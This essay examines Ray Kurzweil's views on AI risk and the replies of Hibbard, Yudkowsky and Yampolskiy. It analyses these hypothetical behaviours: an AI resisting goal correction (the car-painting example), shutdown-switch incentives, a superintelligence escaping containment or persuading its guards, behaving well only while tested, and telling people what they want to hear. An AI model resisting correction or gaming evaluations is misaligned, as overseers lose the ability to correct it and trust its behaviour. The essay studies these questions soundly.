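# Kurzweil's views on AI risk in The Singularity Is Nearer (2024)

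## What is The Singularity Is Nearer, and where does it discuss the dangers of AI?

*The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* is a book by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Viking published it in the United States on 25 June 2024 as the sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In both books Kurzweil argues that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology are improving exponentially, and that around 2045 people will merge with artificial intelligence (AI) and become vastly more intelligent, an event he calls the Singularity. Most of the 2024 book is about the benefits he expects. One late chapter of twenty pages discusses the dangers of four technologies, ending with AI.

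### The author and his employer

According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, Kurzweil was 76 when the book came out and had worked on AI for 61 years. In high school he built a computer and programmed it to write piano music in the style of dead composers. Word of this reached the AI pioneers Frank Rosenblatt and Marvin Minsky. Rosenblatt, at Cornell, was working on the Perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units). Minsky became Kurzweil's mentor at MIT. In the 1970s and 1980s, Kurzweil's work on pattern recognition led to the flatbed scanner and a reading machine for blind people. After a challenge from Stevie Wonder, he also developed a synthesizer that could imitate acoustic instruments. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing him at an event, also credited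 him with the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition, and listed a National Medal of Technology and 21 honorary doctorates.

Kurzweil began forecasting by tracking the price of computing, so that he would not waste years on inventions that no available machine could run. Others also contributed to the idea of the Singularity. Honigmann (2024) points out in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* that the AI researcher I. J. Good wrote of a coming "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the notion of a Singularity in 1993. Kurzweil added a set of dates and the claim that people would join with the machines.

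Kurzweil has worked at Google since 2012, and his title there is now Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Peter Diamandis, a friend who founded Singularity University with him, says he introduced Kurzweil to Google's co-founder Larry Page. The job is relevant to Kurzweil's views on AI risk because Google builds Gemini, one of the two AI models he cites in the 2024 book as signs of progress, and any rule that limited the training of large models would apply to Google. His argument that such limits are hard to make useful therefore suits his employer.

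Kurzweil's job at Google is a reason for care, but it hardly refutes his views. He published his main forecast in 1999, thirteen years before he joined the company, so the job can't explain it. If anything, Google has adopted his vocabulary. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed the company's annual showcase with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Hassabis said in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that the word meant "the era that we're in", which is much looser than Kurzweil's merger of brains and computers.

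Kurzweil's trust in institutions bothered reviewers more, and two publications with little politics in common made nearly the same complaint about it. The New Republic's reviewer found that he generally lacked suspicion about the motives of companies and states. One example was his disappointment that Meta had stopped work on a device that could predict, with 97 percent accuracy, the words its users were thinking. The reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares his liking for innovation that needs no prior permission, but still worried that he overlooks governments that would use AI to watch and censor their own people.

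### The forecasts and the curve behind them

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He treats this as more or less the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He reasons that a machine able to pass would already be well beyond the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. In the 2030s, he expects brain–computer interfaces to connect the upper layers of the human neocortex, the part of the brain he credits with abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. AI will then be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor, which is part of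 why he thinks it will be safe. By 2045, he expects the added computing power to have multiplied human intelligence millions of times.

Kurzweil borrows the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics and insists that it is a metaphor. He writes that exponential growth does not imply infinity, and he means only that people with their present level of intelligence cannot picture what follows. Critics sometimes attribute a stronger claim to him. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for instance, says the name comes from treating the rate of progress as a function that rises toward infinity.

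Kurzweil bases the dates on a chart of how many computations per second one dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, on the best machine of its time from 1939 to 2023. The points fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates exponential growth. He explains this growth by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. He considers Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, only one stretch of a trend that had already run through relays and single transistors before engineers put many transistors on a chip. He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He also says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as when the 2005 book appeared, which matches a doubling every sixteen months over eighteen years.

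Kurzweil explained how he got from the chart to a date in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He had estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and he used the chart to find when the line would reach that level. The line started at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and had reached 135 billion. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but those two figures give about 19 quadrillion, close to the 20 quadrillion in The New Republic. Going from 135 billion to a trillion takes roughly three more doublings, or four years, which from 2023 is a little before 2029.

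The arithmetic is consistent. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that enough cheap computation yields human-level intelligence, because the chart measures only the price of computation. The 2045 date depends on that assumption and also on brain interfaces that do not yet exist in anything like the form Kurzweil describes. The chart also doesn't show whether a machine that powerful would be safe.

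Other forecasts have nevertheless moved toward Kurzweil's first date, 2029. He recalls a Stanford conference, held after he made the forecast in 1999, where the average guess was that human-level AI would take a hundred years. A 2018 survey of experts still gave about 2060. While he was drafting the 2024 book, the consensus on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it had moved to 2029, and it later reached 2026, which he jokes put him among the people with slow timelines.

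### What happened between the two books

In 2005 smartphones barely existed and no computer could hold a sensible conversation. The most relevant change since then came from large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training turns out to let them write, translate and program. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a successor model, GPT-4, which could pass the bar exam, in March 2023.

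The debate about AI's dangers became public in the same months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kurzweil finished his book in 2023, during this debate, and wrote that any book written during exponential change would be out of date by the time it appeared.

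Kurzweil cites language models mostly as evidence that his predictions are on schedule. He calls GPT-4 and Gemini "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence", and values them for turning ordinary speech into working computer code. He thinks people keep underrating such steps because everyone sees a goal as uniquely human until a machine reaches it, and as rather ordinary afterwards. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability was true intelligence.

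Kurzweil does see a drawback in neural networks, which is that their reasoning is hard to inspect, and this is the closest the early chapters come to a safety problem. Older AI programs followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Such rules interact, and *n* of them can combine in 2ⁿ − 1 ways, so ten rules give 1,023 places where something might go wrong and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Past some point, each fix causes more errors than it corrects. Neural networks avoid this because they find their own patterns in the data, which lets their designers solve a problem "without understanding" it. But nobody can read the reasoning off the program either. Kurzweil calls the result a "black box", mentions the researchers in mechanistic interpretability who are trying to look inside it, and leaves open how well they will succeed as the networks grow.

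### Where the dangers come in

In the introduction, Kurzweil warns that if humanity fails to meet the challenges of the 2030s, "our very survival is in question." He names biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as possible sources of an existential catastrophe, one that could end humanity or its future. His two examples are a pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines, not a superintelligent AI that escapes its makers' control.

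The full discussion of AI's dangers is in chapter 7, "Peril", which covers three other subjects as well in its twenty pages (267 to 286). Only a six-page imagined dialogue and the appendix come after it. By comparison, the chapter on how life is getting exponentially better is 84 pages long, though page counts are a crude measure of what an author cares about.

Kurzweil discusses nuclear weapons first, then synthetic biology (the design of new organisms), nanotechnology, and finally AI. In the Cato Institute reviewer's summary of the chapter, AI is a large part of the remedy for the first three perils, or at least compatible with it. Smarter command systems could lower the chance that a faulty sensor starts a nuclear war. Sequencing a new virus faster and using AI to help design the response could produce countermeasures before the virus spreads. Kurzweil wants a planet-wide "immune system"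 of defensive nanobots to counter self-replicating ones. Because the fourth peril is AI itself, he has to look elsewhere for safeguards.

That discussion reached its widest audience through an adapted extract that *TIME* ran on the day the book came out. The extract, *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), begins with military AI and the trouble with the phrase "human control". It then covers the principles that a 2017 conference drew up for AI research, the problem of understanding a mind far superior to one's own, arms races, regulation and market incentives. It is the source of the call for AI that is "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing", the remark that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" any fundamental AI capability, and the verdict "cautiously optimistic". The lines on GPT-4, the black box and human survival come from the book's introduction and first two chapters.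 Because the extract is an adaptation, its wording may differ from the printed chapter in places.

### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field, and Kurzweil expects it in the 2030s. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend and what is good for people. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, adds that the system must keep doing what people want as it becomes more capable, a condition that matters a great deal for Kurzweil's forecasts.

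In the chapter on peril, Kurzweil sorts the risks from superintelligent AI into three kinds. The Cato Institute's reviewer reports these categories without quoting Kurzweil's definitions. The simplest is misuse, in which people use an AI to hurt someone and it works as they intend. For example, a terrorist could get working instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot without any malfunction.

Outer misalignment occurs when designers mean well but give an AI the wrong goal. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might tell its AI to minimise complaints, and the AI might respond by making the complaint form impossible to find. The reviewer refers to harmful "prompts", which is a little narrow because the mistaken goal may be introduced during training, before any user writes a prompt.

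In inner misalignment, the goal may be good, but the AI learns something else while being trained to meet it. Suppose a program learns a video game in which the coin it must collect is always at the right-hand end of the level. It may learn to run to the right rather than to collect the coin, and the designers will not see the difference until someone moves the coin. The reviewer describes inner misalignment as learned methods that lead to undesirable behaviour. Many alignment researchers use the term more strictly, for a learned *goal* that differs from the one in training. They worry about it most because a system can score perfectly on every test its makers have thought of and still have the wrong goal.

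## What did Kurzweil say in 2005 about controlling AI?

In 2005 Kurzweil thought that no technical method could control a superintelligent machine. He wrote in his book that year that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the best protection he could offer was for people to cultivate good values and hope that AI would adopt them. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risks from AI, describe Kurzweil as much more optimistic than Vernor Vinge about humanity's ability to control human-level AI. Kurzweil was certainly more optimistic about the future, but not because he thought people could control AI.

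Kurzweil makes the argument in chapter 8, which covers the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He uses "robotics" mostly to mean strong AI, his term for AI that matches and then exceeds human intelligence. The chapter continues a long exchange with Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 1998 Kurzweil gave Joy the manuscript of his previous book. It alarmed Joy, and in April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* about what could go wrong. Kurzweil agreed with much of it. He says people invite him to debates to speak for the promise of technology, but he often spends most of his time there defending Joy's view that the dangers are real.

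### From viruses to nanobots to AI

Kurzweil listed the dangers in the order he expected them, with each new technology remedying the danger from the one before. Engineered viruses came first. He expected nanobots, robots of roughly molecular size, to end that danger in the 2020s by destroying any virus in the body. (No such nanobots exist as of late 2026.) But nanobots would be more dangerous than viruses. They would be useful only in trillions, and the practical way to make that many is to have them copy themselves, so a fault in whatever stops the copying could be disastrous.

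Kurzweil estimates that living things on Earth contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a nanobot might need a million of them. Converting all life into nanobots would therefore take about 10³⁹ copies, or 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, an estimate he takes from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, this would take about three and a half hours. In practice, nanobots travel slowly and would need weeks to get around the world. An attacker could first spread them so thinly that nobody noticed, using one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Fifty more doublings would then convert the remaining life in about ninety minutes.

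Kurzweil proposes strong AI as the defence against malicious nanobots, because it would be intelligent enough to keep the defences ahead of the attackers. But he calls "unfriendly" AI "an even more compelling existential risk" than self-replicating nanobots, and he has no further technology to defend against it. He acknowledges this at the end of the imaginary conversation that closes the chapter. When his own character says that strong AI will protect people from malevolent nanotechnology, Ned Ludd, the legendary breaker of machines, answers, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil replies, "Indeed."

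Yet Kurzweil gives the greatest danger, AI, the least space. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, found it puzzling that the book's section on dangers describes disasters with viruses and nanobots but none with AI.

### The broadcast architecture

Kurzweil based his view that AI is uncontrollable on a comparison with nanobots. He thought engineers could build a partial safeguard for nanobots, the "broadcast architecture", which he credited to the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle.

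Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain the idea in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A living thing carries a complete set of plans for itself, and so did the early designs for self-copying machines, including a lunar factory that engineers proposed to NASA in 1980. Merkle's design instead keeps the plans in a central computer, which broadcasts instructions to a great many building machines, called constructors. The constructors follow the instructions step by step without storing them, so each one can be smaller and simpler, and the operators can quickly switch the whole population to a new product. Freitas and Merkle also call the system "inherently safe", because a constructor cannot do anything on its own and the copying stops if the broadcast does.

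In Kurzweil's version of the broadcast architecture, a nanobot must obtain its replication codes from a secure central server each time it copies itself. He says that biology cannot do this, so nanotechnology can be safer than biotechnology in at least one respect. Freitas and Merkle cite the living cell as an example of the broadcast architecture, in which the nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without holding any plans. The two statements are compatible because, although the ribosomes depend on a broadcast, the nucleus that sends it is inside the cell, where nobody can switch it off. Kurzweil wanted to replace the nucleus with a tiny computer that takes wireless instructions, so that doctors could stop cancer cells from multiplying.

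Kurzweil did not think the scheme was secure against a determined enemy. If each nanobot were designed to destroy its codes after one use, an attacker could alter the design so that the codes survived and passed to the next generation. If the designers then gave the nanobots too little memory to hold a full set of codes, the attacker could add more. Encryption and expiry dates would help for a while, but he pointed out how easily people had defeated the copy protection on music files. He concluded that each layer of protection "will work only to a certain level of sophistication". He expected such rules to prevent accidents, but to counter deliberate attacks, the defenders would have to keep improving their technology and stay ahead or at most "a quick step behind".

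### Why the safeguard fails for strong AI

Humans plan every one of those attacks, and the nanobots do not try to obtain the codes themselves. A strong AI, however, can plan its own escape. Kurzweil writes that the barriers in the broadcast architecture "rely on the lack of intelligence in nanoengineered entities", and that intelligent entities would, by definition, be clever enough to get past them easily.

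From this he infers that a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" measures that a lesser intelligence has devised. Strong AI would be more intelligent than the humans who devise safeguards against it, so he concludes that no safeguard would hold and that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area."

The rule also explains why he could not reassure himself about AI as he did about other dangers. His favourite precedent was the computer virus. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but programmers answered each new virus with a new defence, and the damage remained a small fraction of the benefit of computers. But the people writing viruses and the people defending against them were about equally clever, so the precedent is weak evidence about who would win if the attacker were far more intelligent than the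 defender.

The rule is too strong as a universal law. Kurzweil's only evidence for "always" is the nanobot case, where he shows only that a good enough attacker can beat each particular defence. "Intelligence" is also a broad term. Yampolskiy, who is himself very pessimistic, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that a programmer can check a fixed noughts-and-crosses program line by line and control it completely. But Kurzweil had in mind a general intelligence far beyond the human level, one that could find flaws in its container or talk its guards into opening it. For that case the rule is at least a sensible working assumption, because human survival shouldn't depend on our having thought of everything that a much cleverer opponent will think of.

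### What was left

At the end of the chapter, Kurzweil lists what governments and researchers should do. He wants much more money for defensive technology, and told Congress that it should be tens of billions of dollars a year. He also wants faster regulatory approval of new medicines and a worldwide programme to test random blood samples for unknown pathogens. But he says that all of these measures "will be inadequate" for AI.

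Kurzweil's "primary strategy" for AI was to raise the odds that future machines would be tolerant, value liberty, and respect diversity and knowledge, by encouraging the same values in society now. He expected AI to develop inside human bodies and institutions, under the pressure of market acceptance, and to absorb the values it found there. He admitted, "If this sounds vague, it is," called the strategy "certainly not foolproof", and conceded that people do not seem to agree on what their values should be. He also did not promise that the effect would last. He expected a "postbiological" era to follow a period in which biological and machine intelligence are closely joined, and said only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential" in that era.

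It is a very weak defence against what he had just called the most compelling of the risks, though he deserves some credit for saying so. He still saw some role for technical work, and in the same list he supported early efforts to work out what defences strong AI will require, with more funding as strong AI gets closer.

Kurzweil discussed only one technical programme, the work on "friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. A friendly AI is one whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. Kurzweil took Yudkowsky's warnings seriously and repeated the point that nobody can recall a strong AI once it is improving itself, so its designers must "get it right the first time". But he found the proposals only "useful for discussion", because it was "infeasible today" to devise strategies that would "absolutely ensure" that future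 AI has human ethics and values.

Read literally, that was correct, and Yudkowsky had already said much the same. His introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) concedes that the field is not advanced enough to say for certain that anyone can create a friendly AI. But the word "absolutely" sets a stricter standard than Kurzweil applied to viruses or nanobots, where he was content to stay a step ahead. If he had held AI to that looser standard, he would have had to ask how far work on friendly AI could improve the odds, and he doesn't.

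### Containing an AI and shaping what it wants

A bigger gap in the argument is that Kurzweil's rule is about barriers, and an AI has a reason to get around a barrier only if the barrier blocks one of its goals. The rule shows at most that people cannot contain a hostile superintelligence, so it leaves open whether they can build one that isn't hostile.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later named these two approaches, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists them in a table. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for example by running it on poor hardware or shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that are good for people. Later researchers have mostly come to hold something like Kurzweil's view of capability control. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such methods are at best temporary and cannot solve the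 problem for a superintelligence. Kurzweil's own strategy, however, is a form of motivation selection. One method in the table is to add AI to a system that is already benign, which is close to what Kurzweil hoped to achieve by merging AI with people.

Yudkowsky's *What is Friendly AI?*, which Kurzweil published on his own website in May 2001 and cites in the notes to the chapter, offers an answer to Kurzweil's argument. In films, Yudkowsky writes, people impose obedience on a machine whose nature resists it, and the story begins when the restraints break. A real AI has no nature until its designers give it one, so surrounding it with safeguards is "like charging a locked door at full speed, only to find the door ajar". Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that safeguards would fail against an AI that had turned hostile, but he thinks the designers have already lost by then.

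The article gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose one absolute goal is to paint cars green. If the managers decide they want red cars, and the AI can understand and modify itself, it will resist the change. It can predict that a new goal would lead it to paint cars red, which is a bad result by its present goal. Kurzweil feared this kind of machine, and a more intelligent version would resist more successfully. If the designers instead build the AI to treat its goal as a best guess about what people want, based on what they have told it, it learns something about its goal when the managers ask for red, and it has a reason to accept the correction. More intelligence would then make it better at working out what the managers meant.

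Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that this would take little effort compared with building the AI itself. That was far too optimistic, and according to Burden et al. he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. But the distinction between containing an AI and shaping its goals still holds.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people sometimes say "impossible" when they have a proof, and sometimes when they mean "I can't see any way to do that." Kurzweil's "inherently impossible" sounds like the first, but his argument supports only the second, so "infeasible today" is more accurate. To show that friendly AI is strictly impossible, he would have needed an argument about every mind that anyone could ever design. Yampolskiy does try to argue for strict impossibility, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He also puts the burden of proof on the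 optimists, since nobody has shown rigorously that the control problem is solvable even in principle. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that alignment will work out, but it doesn't prove that alignment can't.

### Hibbard's reply

In October 2005, Hibbard made this objection directly to Kurzweil. In his review, he quotes Kurzweil's sentence about a greater intelligence circumventing the measures of a lesser one, and replies that it is untrue if designers make the greater intelligence "not want to circumvent protective measures."

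Hibbard had given the reasoning in July 2005, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. He describes a mind as a set of processes that learn by reinforcement. Each process tries out behaviour, receives a reward, and uses a model of the world to work out which actions led to the reward. The mind's intelligence lies in this learning and modelling, while its motives depend on the reward, which the designer can choose separately. Designers therefore don't have to give a machine the competitive motives that evolution gave people.

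Hibbard proposed rewarding the machine for the long-term life satisfaction of all human beings, as they themselves express it. He then had to add several conditions. The machine must give heavy weight to the distant future, or it will favor people's immediate pleasures. It should give priority to the least happy, so that a majority cannot enjoy itself at the expense of a minority. It must also keep counting the dead as people at the lowest possible level of happiness, because otherwise it could improve the total by killing anyone who was incurably miserable. These additions are thoughtful, but they only prevent the disasters that Hibbard happened to foresee.

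Hibbard and Kurzweil agreed on more than the review suggests. In an earlier paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard wrote that trying to constrain such machines by laws "won't work", and that designers should attend to the values that reinforce the machines' learning. That is close to Kurzweil's point about barriers, though Hibbard didn't think barriers were the only technical option.

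To deal with people who build machines with bad values, he also proposed developing law-abiding AIs that could find and eliminate those machines. This applies Kurzweil's own remedy for viruses and nanobots to AI. Kurzweil's rule about greater and lesser intelligence doesn't count against the plan, because the defenders would be as intelligent as the attackers. But someone would have to build a trustworthy AI first.

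Hibbard's logic is sound. Even if people cannot restrain a superintelligence that wants to escape, it does not follow that every superintelligence will want to.

### How would anyone check?

Kurzweil's best answer is to concede the logic and ask how anyone would know that the design had worked. He did not put it this way in 2005, though his chapter contains most of the argument.

Hibbard's own proposal shows the difficulty. In its first version, from 2001, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build what they had learned into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objects that the training examples would fit "a happy person" and "something that looks like a happy person" equally well, and that a powerful machine that had learned the second might fill the world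 with tiny smiling faces.

Hibbard replied in the July 2005 essay to critics who warned of "smiling dolls". He thought it absurd to suppose that people could recognise human happiness better than a superintelligent machine could, and added that the machine would keep relearning what counts as happiness. This isn't a good answer, because the machine might know that a doll is not a person and still have a goal that dolls satisfy. Hibbard's case against Kurzweil depends on distinguishing a machine's knowledge from its goals, but here he relies on its knowledge to correct its goals.

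Testing would not settle the matter, just as it didn't for the game-playing program that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. A superintelligence could do worse, because it could recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. Kurzweil's rule applies here with more force than in his own version, because a test is also a measure devised by a lesser intelligence, and an AI with bad motives would have a strong reason to circumvent it. The designers also couldn't count on learning from their failures. Kurzweil says in the chapter that people "cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks.

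Even in theory, it is hard to define "not wanting to circumvent" a safeguard, including an off switch, which is about the simplest safeguard there is. Burden et al. describe a result by Soares and colleagues about an AI whose designers must decide how much it values being switched off. If it values this too little, it resists. If it values this too much, it behaves so badly that its overseers have to press the switch. If the designers try to make it indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well.

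This defence supports only a more modest claim than Kurzweil made, that in 2005 nobody knew how to give a superintelligence good motives and then show that it had them. That was true, but it is a reason to do the research, which calling the problem "inherently impossible" discourages. The defence also counts against his own strategy of fostering good values in society and hoping that AI absorbs them. That strategy is another way of shaping an AI's motives, and it is harder to check than Hibbard's, because an engineer could at least examine Hibbard's reward and ask what a machine would do to get more of it.

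## Which dangers from AI does the 2024 book name?

The 2024 book gives several examples of how AI could do harm, unlike the 2005 book's section on dangers. Most involve people who misuse an AI or cannot understand what it is doing. Kurzweil gives less attention to an AI that turns against people of its own accord, his main worry about AI in 2005.

### Drones and missile defence

Kurzweil begins with weapons. He calls AI "inherently dual-use", meaning that the same technology can serve peaceful and violent ends. His example is a drone that flies medicine to a hospital when the rainy season has closed the road, but could later carry an explosive there. Both tasks involve finding the building and releasing a package at the right spot, so the drone would not have to be changed. He adds that for more than a decade armed forces have used drones precise enough to send a missile through a chosen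 window on the other side of the world.

The simplest remedy, banning the dangerous ability and keeping the useful one, would not work for the drone because its harmful and useful uses differ only in cargo and intention. The designers control neither after selling it. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil also wants AI that can recognise and reject harmful instructions. That would help with the drone, but humans have less control over a machine that refuses some of its operators' orders, and somebody has to decide in advance which orders it should refuse.

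His second, harder example is a declaration on the military use of AI that the United States issued in early 2023, which urged states to keep ultimate human control over nuclear weapons. Kurzweil thinks "human control" is less clear than it seems. If people authorise a future AI to "stop an incoming nuclear attack," he asks, how much discretion should it have over the method? While following that human order, it might shoot down the missiles, break into the enemy's command network, or destroy missiles that the enemy has not yet launched, which would look very much like starting a war.

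Kurzweil asks about discretion but answers a different question. He says the challenge is that an AI general enough to stop the attack "could also be used for offensive purposes." As with drones, the danger here is that a person turns a useful tool into a weapon. Discretion raises a different problem, because an AI might carry out its orders by a method that nobody wanted. Keeping the AI away from people who would misuse it would not prevent that. Its operators would have to decide which methods to forbid in an emergency that nobody has lived through.

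Even an AI defence that worked perfectly could make a first strike more likely. In Shortform's summary, Kurzweil explains that neither superpower had much reason to strike first during the Cold War, because the other would have retaliated and killed tens or hundreds of millions of people. He worries that as countries develop weapons such as hypersonic missiles, they may misjudge how vulnerable they are to a first strike. A reliable AI shield would add to the danger, because a country that could stop retaliation could attack without fearing it, and its rivals might decide to strike before the shield was ready.

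### Misuse and misalignment

An AI that stops the attack by an unwanted method is a case of outer misalignment, because its operators gave it a goal that left out something they cared about. Shortform reports the same three categories as the Cato Institute's reviewer and adds some examples, though its wording is loose (inner misalignment appears under the heading "Conflicts within oneself").

The book's examples of misuse are a terrorist group that engineers a pandemic, a government that turns AI-controlled drones and weapons on civilians, and a company that uses AI surveillance to manipulate people or gain an unfair advantage. The last two partly answer some reviewers' criticism that Kurzweil trusts states and companies too much. Misuse by governments and companies is also harder to prevent than terrorism. A developer can try to keep terrorists away from a powerful model, but a government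 or large company may be a paying customer or own the model.

Shortform illustrates inner misalignment with an AI that learns to recognise cancer cells. Most of the cancer cells in its training data happen to carry a mutation with no direct link to the disease, so the AI can score well by looking for the mutation. It passes its designers' tests because they use more samples from the same hospital, where the coincidence still holds. If doctors then use it to choose which cells a treatment should destroy, it will select healthy cells that carry the mutation and may spare cancer cells that don't.

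A similar system could go wrong in the other two ways. If its designers told it to find the treatment that leaves the fewest cancer cells but forgot to require that the patient survive, it might recommend a treatment that kills the patient, which would be outer misalignment. If somebody asked it how to kill healthy cells and it answered correctly, that would be misuse. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Restricting access to the system would help against misuse but would not protect a patient whose doctors trusted a faulty classifier.

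The cancer example is realistic, since software already makes mistakes of this kind, and it shows how an AI can learn the wrong thing from good data. But the danger is fairly mild, because a classifier that has learned the wrong pattern doesn't try to hide it, so doctors who followed their patients' progress would eventually notice. Many researchers think the result could be a catastrophe, but that depends on an AI more capable than this classifier, one that understands that people would correct it if they knew.

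Kurzweil says the stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. He also thinks a military race for superintelligence would make misuse more likely and tempt developers to neglect alignment.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

To catch inner misalignment, people have to find out what an AI has learned. In the extract from the chapter on peril, Kurzweil argues that opening the "black box" of a neural network would not be enough. He imagines a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human and can explain its strategy. He thinks even the best human player wouldn't entirely grasp the explanation without cybernetic enhancement. Similarly, he says, people won't be able to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions.

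This argument weakens some of the rules that Kurzweil praises. He attended the 2017 conference at Asilomar in California that produced principles for AI, and he says that governments and AI companies have already adopted some of them. One principle is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Another is that an AI involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. If Kurzweil is right about Go, no unaided human would be competent to audit a superintelligent AI's explanation.

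This matters less if people can trust a decision without fully understanding it, and they often can. Patients rely on surgeons whose reasoning they could not follow, and it is often easier to check an answer than to find it. A weak Go player can't see why a brilliant move works, but he can count the territory at the end of the game and see who won.

This kind of check is unusually easy in Go, though, because the rules define winning and a lost game hurts nobody. If a superintelligence redesigned a country's pension system, there would be no final score, and any harm might appear only after thirty years. In cases like that, people would have to judge the decision by its reasons, which Kurzweil expects to be beyond their understanding.

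Kurzweil warns that an AI may tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that this will be "a growing risk" as the systems become more powerful. This could happen if people train a system by rewarding the answers they approve of, because a convincing falsehood would then earn as much reward as the truth, and more than an unwelcome truth. A more capable system would be better at convincing people, so they would catch fewer of its errors. Kurzweil mentions a research project called "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to get an AI to report everything relevant that it knows.

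### What would "human control" mean?

Kurzweil also doubts whether the word "human" will keep its meaning. The brain–computer interfaces he forecasts would add a nonbiological part to people's decision-making. He expects that part to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, making human thinking "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s. He asks where the human decision-making will be then.

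The conclusion follows if one accepts his premises. Suppose the added part starts with a tenth of the brain's capacity, and its capacity doubles every sixteen months, the rate he gives for the computing power that a dollar buys. It would overtake the brain in about four and a half years. After ten years it would have eighteen times the brain's capacity, and the biological brain would be doing about 5 percent of the thinking. If a general with such a brain approved a nuclear launch, it would be hard to say whether a human had approved it.

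Kurzweil therefore thinks people should stop relying on the "unstable distinction between humans and AI" and work on making AI safe and aligned. He has a point in the long run, because a rule requiring human decisions is useless if nobody can say what counts as one.

But the redefinition doesn't remove the danger. If most of the general's thinking runs on a company's computers, the company could change his thinking with a software update, and he might mistake the new inclination for his own idea. Ensuring that the added part serves his purposes and not somebody else's is the alignment problem again, and in one respect it would be harder than before. People who distrust a chatbot can ignore it or ask someone else, but the general would have little independent judgement left with which to check the machine.

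The argument is also no reason to abandon human control now. People and AI are still easy to tell apart, and by Kurzweil's dates they will be for some years after AGI arrives in 2029. The drones he writes about also don't need a brain interface.

The gap between the arrival of superintelligent AI and the enhancement of human brains could be long. The 2024 book closes with an imagined dialogue between Kurzweil and Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, a review by the lawyer Losey, reports that Kurzweil concedes to her that the Food and Drug Administration could delay the nanobots meant to connect brains to the cloud. He says he allowed for this when he put the Singularity in the 2040s. But such a delay would not hold up a superintelligence in a data centre, so each year of it would be another year that people had to live alongside a far more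 capable AI without the enhancement.

Cassandra suggests that in those years AI might find humans too slow to deal with and decide to do everything itself. Kurzweil doesn't believe it, and replies that people could keep up for a while by communicating through fully immersive virtual reality, until nanobots speed up their brains. Similarly, he says in the introduction to the 2024 book that people will enhance their minds "quickly enough to adapt."

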